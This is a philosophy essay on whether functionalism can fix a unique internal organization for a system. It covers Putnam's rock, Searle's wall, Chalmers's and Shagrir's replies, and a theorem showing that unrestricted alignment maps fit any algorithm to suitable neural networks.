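Functionalists think that two systems that would behave alike in every situation can still differ mentally if their internal organization differs, whereas behaviourists think that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalism therefore requires a fact about how each system is organized. The parity network S1, which copies all three bits and adds them up, shows why this could be a problem, although nobody thinks it has a mind. If being in some mental state meant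 combining bits 1 and 2 before bringing in bit 3, it would be unclear whether S1 was ever in that state.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam later turned against computational functionalism. In his book *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is a set of states with rules that say which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument, which runs as follows:

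1. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
2. Take a rock and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumes that its total physical state is never the same twice, because light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
3. Divide the time into seven minutes. Let s1 be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. No total state belongs to two sets.
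4. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
5. The rock then goes through abababa. If a stands for A and b for B, its history matches the automaton's.
6. Each state also causes the next, according to Putnam, because someone who knew the rock's state and everything that acted on it from outside could calculate what it would do.

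The argument does not depend on the choice of automaton or rock, so if a mind were an automaton of this kind, the rock would have a mind.

A rock has no sensory or motor organs, so it can't implement an automaton that has to respond to inputs with particular outputs. Putnam argued for a weaker claim about such automata, that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, because any system with the right behaviour would also have the internal organization that functionalism requires.

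John Searle made a similar argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the word processor Wordstar. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid this result, but that a deeper problem would remain. He argued that something counts as a computer because someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s, which is not a physical property like mass. A carburettor, by contrast, is defined by the physical effect it produces, so nobody could build one out of pigeons. Searle concluded that computation is always relative to an observer.

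### Structured states and counterfactuals

Chalmers replied that Putnam's rock matches only one run of the automaton. An automaton's rules also determine what would happen in other circumstances. To implement the rule "A is followed by B", a system has to go from a to b however it got into a. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to none of the seven sets. An automaton may also have states that don't occur in a particular run, and Putnam's construction doesn't match them to anything in the rock.

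Chalmers found that these two faults are easy to repair. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. We can assign A and B to the clock's states when the dial is in position 1. If the automaton also has states C and D that follow each other, we can assign them to the clock's states when the dial is in position 2. The rock now follows all the automaton's rules, including those for states it never enters. Chalmers took this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Their states only follow one another in a fixed order, as in a wind-up toy, whereas people would have acted differently if the world had been different.

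Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. One machine might output 0 for every number it receives, while a second works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and also keeps a record of all its inputs, it implements the second machine's automaton. Each sequence of inputs puts the first machine into a different state, which we can label with the state the second would be in after the same inputs.

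Chalmers therefore proposed describing minds as combinatorial state automata. A state of such an automaton is a list of components, each with its own value, like the squares on a chessboard. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and every combination of values must lead to the right next combination. Very few systems meet this condition for a complex automaton. A contrived system could still meet it by having every component record the previous values of all the others, but with three components it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

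Philosophers have since proposed many further conditions. Shagrir's survey lists requirements that the physical states that count as one computational state resemble each other, that the system have a suitable mechanism, and that its states represent something. *Computational Implementation* (2016) instead proposes that a system implements a model if the model accurately describes it, meaning that the system reliably moves between computational states as the model's instructions require. This also excludes the rock, which follows the instructions only by coincidence.

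### From rocks to neural networks

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, that any algorithm for a task fits any suitable network under an unrestricted alignment map, revives this debate. Geiger and colleagues call it an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Both results leave the mapping free to do the work, but the theorem keeps much of what Putnam's critics asked for:

| | Putnam's rock | Theorem on alignment maps |
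|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | None | The network has to do the task |
| What has to match | One actual run | The output after every possible swap |
| States | Unstructured | Variables that researchers can set separately |
| Systems covered | Almost any physical object | Networks that meet the theorem's assumptions |

The theorem most resembles Putnam's weaker claim about systems with the right inputs and outputs. Its assumption that no layer loses information about the input plays the same role as the record of inputs in Chalmers's zero-output machine. In both cases, the system only has to have different internal states for different inputs, and the mapping supplies the rest of the algorithm.

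The theorem threatens the claim that separates functionalism from behaviourism, which is that systems with the same behaviour can have different organizations. Among networks that meet the theorem's assumptions, fitting an algorithm under some map can't distinguish any two that do the same task. The theorem gives no reason to think that rocks have minds, because a rock doesn't do the task. It also doesn't cover S2, the parity network that discards part of the input, or brains, if they discard information in a similar way.

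The cheating system that Chalmers described triples in size at every step, but the theorem's networks don't have to grow. The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, and one such number can hold any amount of detail. Physical networks store only a limited number of digits, so a similar limit may apply to them for algorithms with many steps. For short algorithms, though, the problem already occurs in practice, where trained maps fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly to networks designed around another one.

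Chalmers's requirement that each variable occupy a separate region would block these fits, since an unrestricted map can spread each variable over a whole layer. He warned in 1996 that the structure of the automaton would be lost if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system could set each component's value. But the requirement would also exclude correct explanations that fit only after a rotation, as in the small AND network. Chalmers accepted that it might be too strict, and gave the example of computers with virtual memory, which move a variable from place to place.

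The requirement is also too weak to narrow the candidates to one algorithm. If each neuron counts as a region, all three pairings of bits in S1 meet it.

A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, argues that the original arguments fail for reasons of computational complexity. One way to apply this to networks is to ask how much of the computation the mapping does. An algorithm for the indirect object task was made to fit untrained language models, but the mapping must have been doing most of the task, so it's reasonable to disregard that fit. But complexity doesn't distinguish the three mappings in S1, which are equally simple.

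### One device, two logic gates

Shagrir accepts that conditions like Chalmers's prevent rocks from implementing everything, but he argues that a milder problem remains. His example is an electrical device with two inputs and one output. Each can be at a low voltage (L, 0–3 volts), a medium one (M, 4–6 volts) or a high one (H, 7–10 volts). The table shows the output for each pair of inputs.

| | Input 2: L | Input 2: M | Input 2: H |
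|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1: L** | L | M | M |
| **Input 1: M** | M | M | M |
| **Input 1: H** | M | M | H |

If L and M both count as 0 and H counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If only L counts as 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate. Neither reading resembles Putnam's trick, because each groups neighbouring voltages, treats inputs and outputs in the same way, and correctly predicts the output for every pair of inputs.

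Larger machines can have the same ambiguity. Shagrir combines this device with another that outputs H if exactly one input is H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. If L and M count as 0 and H as 1, the pair adds two binary digits. If only L counts as 0, and M and H count as 1, it is a pair of OR gates. Even the function that the machine computes therefore depends on the grouping, whereas the rival algorithms in the case of S1 have the same inputs and outputs and differ only in the steps in between.

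One reply is that the device is fundamentally a gate with three values, and that AND and OR are two simplified descriptions of it. This is like saying that S1 really takes the parity of three bits in one step and that the three pairings only summarize this. Joe Dewhurst goes further and identifies the computation with the physical mechanism, including its voltages. Dimitri Coelho Mollo objects that two devices with different voltages could then never do the same computation, and suggests defining the computation by the pattern of the table but not the particular voltages.

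Shagrir thinks all these replies make computations too specific. Suppose two sensors do the same job by the same method, but one also responds differently to voltages of 0–1 and 1.5–3, a difference that plays no part in the job. Engineers would still say the sensors do the same computation. On the basic-structure view they do different ones, and if we looked closely enough, perhaps no two devices would ever do the same computation. Shagrir proposes that how a device's states are grouped into values depends on what they represent. If a sensor's L and M outputs both represent apples and its H output represents oranges, L and M count as the same value.

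This solution is awkward for functionalists who want to explain what a state represents by its causal role. They would need to know which computation the system performs to find out what its states represent, but under this solution the computation itself depends on what the states represent. They could avoid this circle by requiring only that a system implement the right automaton to have a mind, and Shagrir agrees that implementation doesn't depend on representation. But a single device may implement two complex automata at once, and each might be enough for a mind.

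Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes a device that outputs H if both inputs are H, L if at least one is L, and M otherwise. It is an AND gate whether M is grouped with L as 0 or with H as 1. When both inputs are M, they count as 0 and 0 under the first grouping and as 1 and 1 under the second. If someone could build a mind entirely from such devices, Shagrir suggests, the same machine might have one experience of a red ball and another of a blue ball at once.

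Chalmers doesn't find this very troubling. He notes that a powerful computer could run two AI programs, and suggests that a mind may belong to a physical system together with an automaton, rather than to the system alone. But the two programs seem an easier case, because they would presumably use different states of the computer, while the two minds in Shagrir's example would share every voltage. Shagrir argues that the additional mind would be deluded about the world and have no effect on it, which makes the computational sufficiency thesis less plausible.

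### How fine is fine-grained?

In 1995 Chalmers proposed a principle of organizational invariance, which says that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of conscious experience. He takes this to be a law of nature, not a definition, so he doesn't claim that experience is identical to organization.

In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. Her functional organization stays the same, so she keeps saying that she sees bright red. If her experience gradually faded, she would be badly wrong about it even though nothing had gone wrong with her reasoning. He thinks it much more plausible that her experience wouldn't change.

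Rival explanations don't undermine this principle if we apply it at the level of neurons, because any algorithm that fits a network also fits a neuron-for-neuron copy of it.

It is hard to say how fine the organization has to be. Chalmers requires a level fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient in the brain. But for parity, each of the three algorithms already determines the output for every input. If determining behaviour were all that mattered, S1 would have three organizations at a sufficient level, and would share one with S2 and another with S3. The principle could then be right for a mind built like S1 only if S2 and S3 both had the same experience as S1, even though S2 and S3 have none of the three algorithms in common.

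### Three options for the functionalist

A functionalist could require a match at the finest relevant level, such as neurons and their connections. S1 and S2 would then have different organizations, whatever algorithms they share. But functionalism would lose much of its appeal, because an octopus's neurons don't correspond one to one with a mammal's, nor do one person's with another's. It's also unclear why the match should stop at neurons rather than extend to ion channels or molecules, where functionalism would become hard to distinguish from the view that mental states are brain states.

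A functionalist might instead disregard detail that makes no difference to behaviour. Chalmers discusses a plausible principle of this kind. If a system implements a simple automaton through a more complicated one, and either would produce the same behaviour, then the system's mental properties come from the simple automaton. But by a standard theorem, any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simplest automaton that also has that behaviour. The principle therefore implies that systems that behave alike are always mentally alike, which leads back to behaviourism. Chalmers concludes that a functionalist who wants to avoid this must reject either the principle or unstructured automata as descriptions of minds. A similar problem may remain for combinatorial automata, because it's hard to say which features are only details of implementation.

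A less drastic option is to require two systems to agree on every admissible model. This doesn't require their neurons to match, and it still distinguishes S1 from S2. However, the result depends on which alignment maps are admissible. If all maps are admissible, all networks covered by the theorem that do the same task count as organized alike. If maps can only use groups of whole neurons, the AND network counts as organized differently from a version that stores its inputs in separate neurons, even though their hidden layers differ only by a rotation.

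Functionalists therefore need a reason to choose one restriction on maps over another, and the reasons interpretability researchers give may not be suitable. Geiger and colleagues prefer maps that help with prediction, and say that the right restrictions may vary with the system and the task. This makes sense for explaining behaviour, but whether someone is in pain shouldn't depend on what other people want to predict. An objective distinction between natural and unnatural states would help, but Chalmers doubts that a suitable one exists.

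Functionalists could also accept that some questions about organization have no answer. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if every system computes everything, a claim about what a particular system computes can still be nontrivial, because it can be false once the context settles how we are regarding the system. A psychologist who asks whether a child and a network solve a puzzle by the same method may be satisfied with an answer that depends on context in this way.

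Some indeterminacy seems harmless for many mental states. There may be no fact about whether a forgetful person still believes something, and few people would reject functionalism for that reason. Conscious experience is a harder case because many people think there is always a fact about whether a creature is in pain, even if nobody can find out. If they are right, and there is sometimes no fact about whether a creature has the relevant functional organization, then pain can't consist in having that organization. A functionalist has to deny that there is always a fact about pain, or show that the organization relevant to pain is always definite.

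### The critics' case

Searle could say that Shagrir's device supports his point better than the wall did. It passes the tests that Chalmers proposed, yet the physical facts don't determine whether M counts as 0 or 1. Chalmers replies to Searle that an observer can choose which description to use, but not whether it is true. The device is an AND gate under one grouping and an OR gate under the other, and both are objective facts. This is a good answer to the charge that computation depends entirely on the observer, but it is less helpful to a functionalist who needs one of those facts, and not the other, to determine what kind of mind a system has.

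Another objection concerns the counterfactuals that Chalmers used against Putnam. Suppose S1 computes its sum with the neurons k1, k2 and k3, as in the original parity network, and receives the input 100. Both k2 and k3 are 0, so we can cut the connection from k2 to the output without changing anything in this run. But the network no longer computes parity, because it would output 2 on the input 110. Its organization has therefore changed, although its run on 100 is the same.

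Chalmers notes that Tim Maudlin raised this problem for conscious experience in 1989. It seems odd that cutting a connection in an inactive part of the brain could change or remove what a person is feeling now. If it can't, then experience depends on what actually happens, not on what would have happened. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open system reproduces the series of states that an automaton goes through in a single run. If that is enough for experience, functionalism again faces the objection that a rock would have experiences.

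Chalmers replies that a mind must at least be able to work in more than one way. A videotape of someone's life goes through a matching series of states, but it isn't a thinking system. This reply is convincing for intelligence, which we normally understand as an ability to cope with different situations. It is less clear that a momentary pain requires this ability. Chalmers says that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment.

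Some critics would reject functionalism even if every system had exactly one organization. In one thought experiment, the population of China imitates a brain, with each person doing the job of one neuron and passing on signals by telephone. The system has the same organization as the brain down to the level of neurons, but many people find it hard to believe that it could feel pain. Chalmers's principle implies that it would, and his argument about replacing neurons is a reason to take this seriously, since each step from a brain to such a system could be very small. Critics who still find the conclusion absurd object to the idea that organization is enough for experience, so they would have no reason to change their minds if researchers found a way to single out one algorithm.
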